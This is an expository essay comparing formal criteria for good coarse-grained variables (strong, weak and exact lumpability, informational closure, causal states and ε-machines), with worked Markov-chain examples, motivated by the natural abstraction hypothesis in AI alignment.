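# Do competing formal criteria for good coarse-grained variables pick out the same abstractions?

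## Coarse-graining and the search for a test of good variables

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with a simpler one. The standard example is a gas. A complete description of a litre of air, called a microstate, would list the position and velocity of more than 10²² molecules. An engineer describes the same air by its temperature, pressure and volume. Each combination of values for those quantities is a macrostate, an enormous group of microstates that the engineer treats as one. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, illustrates the two terms with a box of 100 coins. Only one microstate has all heads, while about 10²⁹ microstates share the macrostate of 50 heads and 50 tails.

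Mathematically, a coarse-graining is a function that assigns every microstate to one macrostate, which partitions the microstates into blocks that do not overlap. The function does not have to be useful. For example, it could sort the microstates of a gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is odd or even. This label is as well defined as temperature, but nobody has any use for it. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore ask, "why is one such partition better than another?"

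Temperature has several merits that the odd-even label lacks. First, it lasts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that in a box of perfectly elastic balls, chaotic collisions erase almost everything about the starting positions and velocities but leave the total energy unchanged. Second, a few thermodynamic variables predict many quantities of interest with very little computation, the merit that most concerns Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014) in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*. Third, people can act on temperature. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) observe in *Software in the natural world* that changing the momentum of one particular molecule in a glass of water is almost impossible, while warming the glass is easy. Finally, a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature everywhere, so observers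 who sample two distant chunks will measure the same value. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use this as their canonical example of a variable that different minds could share.

Different formal criteria build on different merits from this list. Temperature has all of these merits, so we cannot tell from this example whether they generally occur together.

Even temperature is a good variable only relative to a question and a time scale. Shalizi and Moore imagine someone who measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of ideal gas once a year. By the second reading, molecular motion has mixed the gas so thoroughly that the first reading has no predictive value. They also note that physicists describe the same fluid at several levels, using local densities for some purposes and system-wide averages for others, and that both descriptions are valid. But some descriptions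 differ only in name. For an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume give exactly the same macrostates as temperature and entropy. A comparison of criteria therefore has to compare the partitions they select, regardless of how the blocks are labelled.

### A four-state example

A gas is too large to work through by hand, but most of the criteria can be studied in a simpler setting, a Markov chain. This is a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. Its transition matrix is a table in which each row gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. Our example is an imaginary object with two hot microstates, 1 and 2, and two cold ones, 3 and 4.

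| Current state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hot) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 (hot) | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 (cold) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 (cold) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

Wherever the object starts, in the long run it spends 3/8 of its time in state 1, 1/8 in state 2, 3/8 in state 3 and 1/8 in state 4. This is the stationary distribution, the one that a further step leaves unchanged. For state 1, the arithmetic is 3/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 3/4 + 3/8 × 1/4 = 3/8.

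Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and the four-state object, observed at a random moment in its long run, has 1.81 bits. For comparison, Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and molecule number. Its internal energy, the only macroscopic quantity that can still fluctuate, has an entropy of 33.3 bits, while its microstate has an entropy of 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits.

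Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Knowing the object's current state reduces uncertainty about the next state from 1.81 bits to 1.33 bits. This reduction of 0.48 bits is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the amount of information Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z.

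This last quantity is the useful one for judging a partition. It measures how much knowing the exact microstate would help an observer who sees only the object's current block and wants to predict the next block. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, interpret it as a flow of information from the detailed level up to the coarse one. Its values under the stationary distribution, for three ways of splitting the four states into pairs, are as follows.

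| Blocks | Bits the current block gives about the next block | Further bits from the microstate |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4}, hot and cold | 0.19 | 0 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 0 | 0 |

The hot-cold split behaves like temperature. Each hot state turns cold, and each cold state turns hot, with probability 1/4, so once an observer knows that the object is hot, learning which hot state it occupies doesn't help predict whether it will be hot or cold next. The second split mixes states that behave differently, because the object stays in its block half the time from state 1 but always leaves from state 4. This partition discards most of the information that an observer could use to predict the next block.

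The third split calls for caution. Each of the four states leads to the block {1,3} with probability 3/4, so the sequence of blocks is a series of tosses of the same biased coin. Knowing the microstate doesn't improve the forecast, but only because the next block is independent of the current state.

### Why counting partitions calls for a criterion

Four states have only 15 partitions, so every one can be checked. One partition has a single block, seven have two blocks, six have three, and one gives each state its own block. In the example above, the microstate adds no predictive information in exactly four of them: the hot-cold split, the coin-toss split, the single block and the partition with every state separate. The last passes because it hides nothing. The single block passes because its future is certain, but Shalizi and Moore dismiss it because lumping everything together gives correct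 predictions while capturing nothing important. The requirement therefore admits two useless partitions and one that simplifies nothing. A criterion needs a further condition to exclude these three, and different criteria add different conditions.

The number of possible partitions grows quickly with the number of states. Three on-off switches have eight joint states, which can be partitioned in 4,140 ways. Four switches have 16 joint states and more than ten billion partitions. A gas or a brain has far too many partitions to inspect one at a time.

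Learners face the same problem. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth considers the yes-or-no rules that could decide whether a one-megabyte image contains an apple. Each rule partitions the possible images into two blocks. Wentworth estimates that there are roughly two to the power of two-to-the-million such rules, yet a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples, so the baby must already favour some groupings over others. A formal criterion for good variables is partly a guess at what such a preference could be.

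### The distribution a system settles into and the one an experimenter imposes

All the figures in bits above use the stationary distribution, which describes how often an observer would see each state over a long time. An experimenter could instead set the object to one of its four states, each with probability 1/4, and then watch one step. The transition matrix is the same, but the mutual information between current and next state rises from 0.48 to 0.66 bits. The next state is more predictable from states 2 and 4, which now account for half of the cases instead of a quarter.

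Informational closure and causal states, in their usual form, concern the process as it runs by itself. Effective information instead uses a distribution set by the experimenter, in which each of n states has probability 1/n, as *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) explains. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) stresses that the result then depends only on the transition matrix, which is one attraction of this choice. Strong lumpability also depends only on the matrix, but it needs no distribution over current states.

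*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) gives arguments against both distributions. If causal strength depended on observed frequencies, a light switch's power over its bulb would vary with how often people used it, and a system that had settled into a single state would have no causation in it. Setting the states uniformly at random avoids these results and removes the influence of any common cause of the current and next states, but it also gives remote possibilities the same weight as likely ones. Suppose a friend promises to water a plant, forgets, and the plant dies. On a uniform distribution, the Queen of England's failure to water it counts as much as the friend's. The paper argues that the uniform distribution works best where the modeller has already narrowed the states to sensible ones, as in a set of logic gates.

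Coarse-graining changes what "uniform" means. For a coarse description, *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) gives each macrostate equal probability, then divides it evenly among the microstates inside. If one macrostate contains state 1 and the other contains states 2, 3 and 4, state 1 receives probability 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. In the detailed description, each state has probability 1/4.

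The formula for mutual information is the same for any distribution, but the interpretation changes. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) notes that mutual information supports claims about prediction when the distribution comes from passive observation, and claims about causes when it comes from active intervention. Two criteria may therefore disagree about a partition because they measure different things, or only because they weight the states differently.

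### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Agreement between criteria matters most for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The hypothesis is that a wide range of minds learning about the same world will come to use roughly the same abstractions. Wentworth's project plan, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, breaks it into a claim about physics (what matters far away from a system fits into a summary much smaller than the system), a claim about people (those summaries are the concepts that humans use) and a claim about learners (many kinds of mind find the same summaries). If all of this is true, researchers can hope to find human concepts inside a neural network. As evidence of convergence, Wentworth and Lorell cite the fact that human language works at all, and the similar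 internal representations that separate neural networks develop. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* believed that useful abstractions exist but not that there is a unique set of them, and thought that uniqueness was the claim that would make alignment much easier. If all reasonable criteria favoured the same variables, a mind could arrive at them by following any of the criteria. If the criteria diverge, "natural" has more than one meaning, and the hypothesis needs a further argument that real learners all follow the same criterion.

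### Tests, constructions and scores

The criteria also differ in what they produce. Some accept or reject a proposed variable. Informational closure is one of these. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) counts a coarse-graining as a macroscopic variable if the detailed past predicts the coarse future no better than the coarse past does. Such a test can pass many partitions, as the four-state example showed, or no interesting ones.

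The theory of causal states instead constructs variables from a stream of observations by grouping together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions. No one has to propose a candidate, but someone does have to choose what to observe. Shalizi and Moore accept that this choice is subjective and hold that the dynamics of the system determine everything after it.

Effective information gives each partition a score. One partition always scores highest (or several tie), even in a system with no good coarse variable, and the top partition may fail other criteria. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the original theory of causal emergence picks the partition with the highest effective information, regardless of any failure of closure that results. Wolpert and colleagues use a different score, which weighs accuracy against the computation and measurement required.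 Shalizi and Moore divide the information that a state carries about the future by all the information in the state. For their argon sample, they obtain 0.87 for the energy with a time step of a millisecond, and 0.5 for the microstate with a time step of a nanosecond.

A criterion can serve in more than one of these roles. A test becomes a score when an analyst records how badly a variable fails it, and an analyst can use the construction of causal states as a test by checking whether a proposed variable matches its own causal states. The table gives each criterion in its basic form.

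| Criterion | Question about the coarse variable | What the criterion does |
|---|---|---|
| Strong lumpability | Is it a Markov chain in its own right, whatever the starting distribution? | Accepts or rejects |
| Weak lumpability | Is it a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution? | Accepts or rejects |
| Informational closure | Is its own past as good a guide to its future as the microstate? | Accepts or rejects |
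| Causal states | What is the smallest summary of the past that loses no prediction? | Constructs |
| Computational closure | Are its causal states a coarse-graining of the detailed system's causal states? | Accepts or rejects |
| Effective information | How much does its current value, set at random, reveal about its next value? | Scores and ranks |
| Natural latent | Does it account for everything the parts of the system share, and can an observer read it off any one part? | Accepts or rejects |

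## Lumpability and informational closure: can the coarse variable predict itself?

The hot-cold split of the four-state object did well because an observer who follows only hot and cold gains nothing from knowing the microstate. Probability theory and information theory each turn this property into a criterion. Lumpability, from probability theory, requires the coarse process to be a Markov chain in its own right. Informational closure, from information theory, requires that the microstate add nothing to forecasts of the coarse variable. The two criteria agree on most simple examples, and the exceptions show what each one measures.

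### Strong and weak lumpability

In a chain with three states, a, b and c, merging a and b into one block gives a strong lumping if and only if p(c|a) = p(c|b), where p(c|a) is the probability that the chain moves from a to c in one step. This condition is enough because the probability of staying in {a,b} is one minus the probability of leaving, so it agrees as well, and the block {c} has only one state. How the chain moves between a and b, and how it divides its returns from c between them, don't affect lumpability. If both exit probabilities are 1/4, the coarse process leaves {a,b} with probability 1/4 at each step it spends there, regardless of its history.

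The general rule is a theorem from John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook on finite Markov chains. As Atay and colleagues restate it, a chain is lumpable for a given partition if and only if, for any blocks A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B. These probabilities are the entries of the coarse chain's transition matrix.

The following chain fails the test.

| Current state | to a | to b | to c |
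|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Here p(c|a) is 0 and p(c|b) is 1/2. Suppose the chain starts in a and an observer sees only the blocks. The chance of a move to c is 0 at the first step, 1/8 at the second and 5/28 at the third, provided the chain has not yet left {a,b}. But once the chain has visited c and come back, the chance is 1/4. The observer predicts better by remembering past blocks, so the coarse process is not a Markov chain.

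If the same chain starts with a and b equally likely, it leaves the pair with probability 1/4 at the first step and is in a or b with probability 3/8 each. The two states are therefore still equally likely if the chain stays, and a return from c also lands on a and b with equal probability. The exit probability remains 1/4, so the chain is weakly lumpable. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) defines strong lumpability as requiring a Markov coarse process for all starting distributions, and weak lumpability as requiring one for at least one starting distribution.

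An analyst can always fill in a coarse transition matrix by averaging over the microstates in each block, weighted by how often the system occupies them. In the long run this chain spends 2/5 of its time in a, 2/5 in b and 1/5 in c, so the averaged exit probability is 1/4. Whether that number is correct depends on how the chain is started. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*, give the averaging formula for continuous-time chains and warn that the process it describes is in general not Markovian. Under strong lumpability the weights don't affect the result, because every microstate in the block contributes the same value.

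### Two meanings of "exact lumpability"

The terminology is inconsistent. Strong lumpability is also called ordinary lumpability, and some authors just write "lumping", which *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) notes can be confusing. "Exact lumpability" is more confusing because it has two unrelated meanings. Loosely, it means that lumpability holds without error rather than approximately. Technically, it is a separate condition on incoming probabilities, which Schweitzer introduced in 1984 and Buchholz developed in the 1990s. Both senses can appear together. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) discusses "exact aggregation", a reduction without error, and explains that exact lumpability in the technical sense does not guarantee it alone, because the starting distribution also matters.

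The technical condition is that any two states in the same block must have the same total one-step probability of being reached from any given block, where the total is the sum over that origin block's states. In the three-state chain above, the total from {a,b} is 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 into a and 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 into b. From c, the probability is 1/2 into each. Merging a and b is therefore exactly lumpable, although it is not strongly lumpable.

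Strong and exact lumpability both make the coarse process Markov, but in opposite ways. Under strong lumpability, knowing which microstate the system occupies within its current block would not change the probabilities for the next block. Under exact lumpability, knowing the microstate could change them a lot, but the history of blocks gives no information about which microstate in the current block the system occupies, provided the chain starts with the right proportions inside each block. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) treats the two conditions as opposite extremes of weak lumpability. According to *Coupling Markov chains*, the vast majority of weak lumpings in the literature are strong or exact, and the exact ones tend to be the surprising ones.

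Marin and Rossi prove in *On the relations between Markov chain lumpability and reversibility* that an exact lumping of a chain is a strong lumping of the reversed chain. In the three-state example, the long-run probability that the chain was in c one step ago is 1/4 whether it is now in a or b, so the reversed chain moves to c with the same probability from either state.

The technical sense itself has two versions. Under the condition just described, all the microstates in a block must be equally common in the long run, as Romanello and colleagues point out. The hot-cold split fails this condition because state 1 is three times as common as state 2. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks* uses a wider definition that allows any fixed proportions, as long as the history of blocks never shifts them. The hot-cold split satisfies this wider definition. Below, the term always refers to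 incoming probabilities, not just to the absence of error.

### Informational closure, from organisms to levels

Let X be the detailed process and Y the coarse one. Y is informationally closed when

I(X past; Y future | Y past) = 0.

Given the history of Y, the history of X adds no information about what Y will do next. Equivalently, Rosas and colleagues require that the past of Y and the past of X carry the same amount of information about the future of Y.

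Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced informational closure in 2006 to measure how autonomous an organism is from its environment, not to study levels of description. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses the same formalism to locate the boundaries of biological individuals. For a system with state S and an environment with state E, it measures the failure of closure as I(S next; E now | S now), the information that the environment gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's current state already gives. A closed system can still be affected by its environment. If a plant has an internal clock that tracks the sun perfectly, daylight can affect the plant at every moment, but an observer who knows the clock's state learns nothing more from the daylight.

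A rock in an empty room is also closed, which is why Bertschinger's group distinguished a non-trivial form of closure. It is the information that the environment carries about the system's next state, minus the part of it that is new to the system:

I(S next; E now) − I(S next; E now | S now).

This is large for the plant and zero for the rock. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, recall that the formula was meant to describe a system that models its surroundings, while assuming nothing about the system's internal structure or about explicit representations. They examine the formula for a simple statistical learner that updates its beliefs about a stream of random data.

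To apply this idea to coarse-graining, we replace the environment with the microscopic description. Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) define a level of a complex system as one that admits a closed description in its own terms, and compare four ways of making that precise. Atay and colleagues use this idea to distinguish levels from scales. A scale is a property of the measurement, like the resolution of a microscope, and anyone can choose one, but a level exists only if the system admits a closed description there. For a deterministic system, they require that letting the microstate evolve and then coarse-graining it gives the same result as coarse-graining it first and then letting the macrostate evolve by a rule of its own.

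Definitions of closure differ in how much of the coarse past the observer may use. Atay and colleagues allow only the current macrostate, and the figures for the four-state example followed this version. Rosas and colleagues allow the whole history. Suppose a chain cycles from a to b to c and back to a without fail, and an observer sees only {a,b} and {c}. From the current block alone, the observer often cannot tell whether c comes next, and the microstate would supply 2/3 of a bit per step on average. But an observer who remembers the previous block knows exactly where the chain is. The coarse variable is closed with memory and open without it. Atay and colleagues derive an identity that covers both cases:

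I(Y next; X now | Y now) = I(Y next; earlier Y | Y now) + I(Y next; X now | Y now and earlier).

The left side is the one-step gap. The first term on the right is memory, the amount by which the coarse process fails to be Markov, and the last is the closure gap that remains even for an observer with a complete record of the coarse process. In the cycle, the entire 2/3 of a bit is memory. In the three-state chain in the table, the long-run one-step gap is 0.25 bits and the memory term is zero, so a longer record of the blocks doesn't recover any of the missing information. A coarse process can therefore be a Markov chain even when the fine-grained state would help predict its next step.

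Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, arrive at the same condition from neuroscience. Their test is that the transfer entropy from X to Y, the information that X's past adds about Y's next value, is zero. They identify this as informational closure in Bertschinger's sense. They add the option of conditioning on an environment as well as on the coarse past, so wind need not make a variable describing a flock fail the test. The measure does not change when someone relabels the states or switches units. The relation is also transitive: if Y is independent of X, and Z is a coarser variable independent of Y, then Z is independent of X, so independent variables can nest inside one another. For linear systems, the measure has a closed-form expression, so a computer can search for independent variables rather than only test those that someone proposes.

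### Why closure filters and does not choose

As in the four-state example, a constant (the single block) and the full microstate pass in every system. A conserved quantity passes too, because its past fixes its future. Pure noise, like the coin-toss split, also passes if it is independent of the system's past.

Lumpability has much the same weakness. Romanello and colleagues note that every chain is strongly lumpable if each state has its own block or if all states share one block.

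Barnett and Seth describe two interacting variables, the second of which is fresh random noise at each step. The second variable, taken as the coarse description, is dynamically independent. Suppose we add to it a fraction of the noise that struck the first variable one step earlier. Watched alone, it is still white noise, but someone with the full microscopic record can now predict part of it, so it is no longer dynamically independent. Closure is therefore a relation between two levels, and nobody can establish it from the coarse data alone. Because white noise is Markovian, the example also corrects a remark elsewhere in their paper that any Markovian coarse variable is automatically dynamically independent.

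Conserved quantities are important cases too. Barnett and Seth's introductory example is a galaxy, whose average position and total momentum evolve without reference to individual stars. For smooth deterministic systems in continuous time, they report in preliminary work that all the independent variables are built from conserved quantities and one variable that acts like a clock. Excluding conserved quantities would be odd, since temperature persists only because energy is conserved. But a criterion that admits them also admits any function of them, including whether the total energy, rounded to the nearest joule, is an even number.

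The number of coarse variables that satisfy closure depends heavily on the kind of system. Barnett and Seth show this for linear systems with noise by counting equations. A coarse variable of m dimensions, taken from a system of n, has m(n − m) adjustable parameters. If the next state depends only on the current one, closure imposes m(n − m) equations on those parameters, so closed variables should typically exist at every scale. If the next state depends on the last p states, closure imposes p times as many equations on the same number of parameters, so typically no variables are closed between the trivial extremes. An analyst then has to settle for variables that are nearly closed.

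Their worked example has nine variables and a memory of seven steps, wired so that closed variables exist. The search found one perfectly independent variable with two dimensions and one with six, the smaller nested inside the larger, but none with five. Both are nontrivial and fully closed, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Requiring the variable to predict itself

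The obvious fix is to require that the variable carry some information about its own future, so that I(Y past; Y future) is above zero. This excludes constants and noise, for which the quantity is zero. Krakauer and colleagues use the one-step version as a measure of autonomy, and Granger emergence, an earlier measure of Seth's, has a similar requirement. In the four-state example, this threshold works well because it removes the single block and the coin-toss split and keeps hot-cold.

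The number of bits a variable carries about its own next value is a poor score for choosing a coarse description. The full microstate scores 0.48 bits and hot-cold scores 0.19. Merging states can only discard information, so no coarse description can score higher than the microstate. Krakauer and colleagues face the same problem when they look for the boundary of an organism, because widening the boundary can never lower autonomy. They stop widening when a further variable brings no gain, which is sensible for organisms. Applied to levels of description, that rule would accept a coarse description only if it lost no predictive information, and hot-cold would fail.

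Non-trivial closure, which distinguished the plant from the rock, does not help here. If the microstate replaces the environment, the formula becomes I(Y next; X now) − I(Y next; X now | Y now). Since the microstate determines the macrostate, this reduces to I(Y next; Y now), the self-prediction score. The distinction between trivial and non-trivial closure matters only when there is an environment outside the system. Barnett and Seth describe a proposal by Chang and colleagues that keeps the roles of microstate and environment apart by requiring a variable to be closed against both together, and non-trivially closed against the environment.

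Barnett and Seth themselves decline to make this repair. They consider it a merit that noise passes the test, because it is worth knowing if a system contains a component that is completely random at some scale. An analyst could then factor that component out and see the remaining structure more clearly. This is a fair defence of closure as a tool for exploring a system, but it implies that closure alone does not identify good variables.

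### Comparing causal states in place of raw variables

Rosas and colleagues keep the same test but count distinct computations instead of closed variables. For each closed variable, they find the causal states, which are groups of pasts that give the same forecast. Two closed variables with equivalent causal states carry out the same computation, so they count as one.

This deals with noise. Every past of a noise process leads to the same forecast, so all pasts fall into a single causal state, as they do for a constant. It also removes duplicates. If a system contains two perfect copies of one process, each copy is a closed variable, and we would count two emergent levels by closure alone, when there is only one.

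Some conserved quantities store information and others are merely constant, as Rosas and colleagues illustrate with cellular automata, rows of on-off cells that update by a fixed rule. They arrange the cells in a ring and track the row's parity, meaning whether the number of "on" cells is odd or even. Under rule 150, a cell is next on if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Each "on" cell therefore counts three times towards the next total, which leaves the parity unchanged. The parity stores one bit permanently and has two causal states. Under rule 60, which uses the cell and only one neighbour, each "on" cell counts twice, so the parity is always even after the first step. It is then a constant, with one causal state. Both parities satisfy closure, but the comparison of causal states keeps only the parity under rule 150.

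In the four-state example, the comparison reduces the four partitions that passed to three distinct entries, since the coin-toss split now coincides with the single block. The three are the trivial description, hot-cold, and the full microstate, in which all four states are causally distinct. Hot-cold stands out only as the one entry between the two extremes. Rosas and colleagues do not try to choose one level. They want the entire hierarchy, to show which computations take place at which level, and would keep all ten levels of a system with ten nested levels that compute different things.

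## Causal states: the smallest summary of the past that loses no prediction

Causal states come from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. The theory groups pasts, which are complete records of what an observer has seen so far, whereas lumpability groups a system's momentary states.

### Grouping pasts by their forecasts

Two pasts belong to the same causal state when

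P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2)

for every possible future of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe a way to reach this partition in stages. An analyst first puts together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next observation, then divides each group wherever its members disagree about the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the limit of these divisions.

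A standard example is the even process, which produces a string of 0s and 1s, such as 0110011110, in which every unbroken run of 1s has an even length. An analyst who doesn't know this rule but has a very long sample would find that two thirds of the symbols are 1s. The next symbol is 0 or 1 equally often after a 0, and also after a 0 followed by two 1s. It is always 1 after a 0 followed by one or three 1s. The pasts fall into two groups, A with an even number of 1s since the last 0 (including none) and B with an odd number.

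The analyst still has to check that longer futures don't split these groups further. In *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that groups predict futures of any length as well as the whole past does if they predict the next symbol that well and if the current group and the next symbol together determine the next group. A and B meet both conditions, so they are the causal states of the even process.

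| Current causal state | Next symbol 0 | Next symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (even number of 1s since the last 0) | probability 1/2, stays in A | probability 1/2, moves to B |
| B (odd number of 1s since the last 0) | never | probability 1, moves to A |

This table is the ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of the process. It lists the causal states and, for each one, the probability of each next symbol and the state that symbol leads to. A state and a symbol together determine the next state, a property called unifilarity. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) describes the ε-machine as the minimal unifilar model of a process, and each process has only one.

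In a finite sample, frequencies rarely match exactly, so the analyst needs a statistical test. The algorithm of Shalizi and colleagues starts with a single state, as if the symbols were independent. It then tests longer and longer pasts to see whether each predicts the next symbol differently from the state that contains it. If a past does, the algorithm moves it to an existing state with a matching forecast, or to a new state if none matches.

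An observer who starts watching the even process in the middle of a run of 1s can't tell A from B until a 0 appears. The theory gives such pasts their own causal states, which *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls transient because the machine may pass through them but will not return. A single 0 tells the observer that the process is in A, and each later symbol determines the next state. Analysts usually leave the transient states out of the final model, as in the figures below.

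### Why causal states form a Markov chain

The even process is not a Markov chain of any finite order over its symbols. A long enough run of 1s fills a memory of any fixed length, so the observer cannot tell whether the length of the run so far is odd or even. With the memory full of 1s, the best forecast under the long-run distribution is a 3/4 chance of another 1 if the memory holds an odd number of symbols, and 2/3 if it holds an even number. Someone who knows where the run began can give the correct probability, which is either 1/2 or 1.

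The causal states A and B form a Markov chain. From A the process moves to A or B with probability 1/2 each, and from B it always moves to A, regardless of how it got there. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states of every stationary process, one whose statistics don't change over time, form a Markov chain. Suppose two pasts give the same forecasts for all futures, and the same symbol then follows both. The extended pasts must also give the same forecasts. If they gave different probabilities for some later string, the original pasts would have given different probabilities for the symbol followed by that string. The next causal state therefore depends only on the current one and the next symbol, and the probability of that symbol depends only on the current causal state.

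A causal state captures everything in the past that helps predict the future, so also knowing earlier states would not improve the prediction. This Markov property is not evidence that causal states are a natural level of description, because the construction guarantees it for any stationary stream, however arbitrary the choice of what to record.

### Why no smaller summary predicts as well

Any grouping of pasts that predicts as well as the causal states can divide those states further, but it can't put pasts from different states in the same group, except for pasts with probability zero. If a group mixed pasts from two causal states, its forecast would be an average of two different forecasts. The entropy of that average is higher than the average of the two entropies, so some prediction would get worse. The causal states are therefore the coarsest summary that loses no prediction, and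 the same argument shows that they are unique.

We can try both changes on the even process. In the long run it spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B, so the causal state has an entropy of 0.92 bits. An observer who knows the state has 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the next symbol. If we merge A and B, the observer has nothing to remember, but the uncertainty rises to 0.92 bits. If we instead split A according to whether the last symbol was a 0 or the end of a pair of 1s, the forecasts don't improve, and the observer has to remember 1.58 bits.

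Causal states lose no prediction about futures of any length, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call the "hardest job". An observer who needs to predict less can use a coarser summary. In the chain that cycles from a to b to c, someone who only wants to know whether c comes next needs to distinguish b from the other two states. To forecast two steps ahead as well, the observer needs to distinguish all three. The causal states are a, b and c regardless of which forecast the observer wants.

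### Statistical complexity, excess entropy and crypticity

Let S be the current causal state. Statistical complexity is its entropy,

C = H(S),

the average number of bits that an optimal predictor has to remember. Excess entropy is the information that the past holds about the future:

E = I(past; future).

Crypticity is the uncertainty about the current causal state that remains for someone who sees the whole future:

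χ = H(S | future).

The causal state captures all the information the past contains about the future, so E = I(S; future) = H(S) − H(S | future). Therefore C = E + χ. The crypticity χ is never negative, so C, the memory required for prediction, is at least E.

In the even process the difference is zero. The number of 1s before the next 0 is odd if the process is in B and even if it is in A, so an observer could determine the current state from the future as well as from the past. The difference is positive for the golden mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row and produces either symbol with probability 1/2 after a 1. Its causal states correspond to the last symbol and have the same probabilities as those of the even process, 2/3 and 1/3. But if the next symbol is a 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the last symbol is equally likely to have been a 0 or a 1, and later symbols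 give no further information about which it was. This leaves one bit of uncertainty in those cases, so the crypticity is 2/3 of a bit.

| Process | C (bits) | E (bits) | χ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin, 1s two thirds of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even process | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Golden mean process | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Random insertion process | 1.52 | 1.25 | 0.28 |

The figure for the coin is from *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), and the others are from Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*. The first three processes all produce 1s two thirds of the time, so the frequency of symbols reveals nothing about their structure. Nor does the length of memory. As Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, point out, the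 even process is not Markov of any finite order and still has zero crypticity. The golden mean process needs only the last symbol, but most of what a predictor must remember never shows up in the future. (The word "crypticity" has two uses. Ellison and colleagues add the same quantity for the process run backwards, which gives 1.33 bits for the golden mean process.)

Shalizi and Moore score a variable by the share of its information that is about the future. For causal states, this score is E/C, the excess entropy divided by the statistical complexity. It is 1 for the even process and 0.27 for the golden mean process, although both sets of causal states are optimal. A variable can therefore be the smallest lossless summary of the past and still provide little predictive information per bit of memory.

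The causal states can also depend on the direction of time, as the random insertion process shows. It produces a random bit, then a 1, but whenever the random bit is a 0 it inserts another random bit before the 1. With fair bits, predicting later symbols from earlier ones requires three causal states and 1.52 bits of memory, while inferring earlier symbols from later ones requires four states and 1.85 bits. Excess entropy is the same in both directions, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Ellison and colleagues also warn that direct estimates of excess entropy from data can converge extremely slowly, even for the two-state even process, and they calculate it from the ε-machine instead.

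### Two machines for one coarse variable

A coarse variable Z computed from a detailed process X adds a second stream, and Rosas and colleagues distinguish three machines for this case. The new one, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), groups together pasts of X that give the same predictions about Z.

| Machine | Pasts that it groups | Future that it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| ε-machine of X | pasts of X | X |
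| ε-machine of Z | pasts of Z | Z |
| υ-machine of Z | pasts of X | Z |

The υ-machine keeps every microscopic distinction that helps predict Z's future and no others. The ε-machine of Z gives the best possible prediction of that future without access to X. If the causal states of the two machines correspond one to one, Z is causally closed, because Z's own past then contains every distinction that helps predict its future. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure.

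Computational closure instead compares the two ε-machines. Z is computationally closed when the causal states of Z are a coarse-graining of the causal states of X. An analyst can then build the coarse model either by coarse-graining the data and finding the causal states of the result, or by finding the causal states of X and merging some of them.

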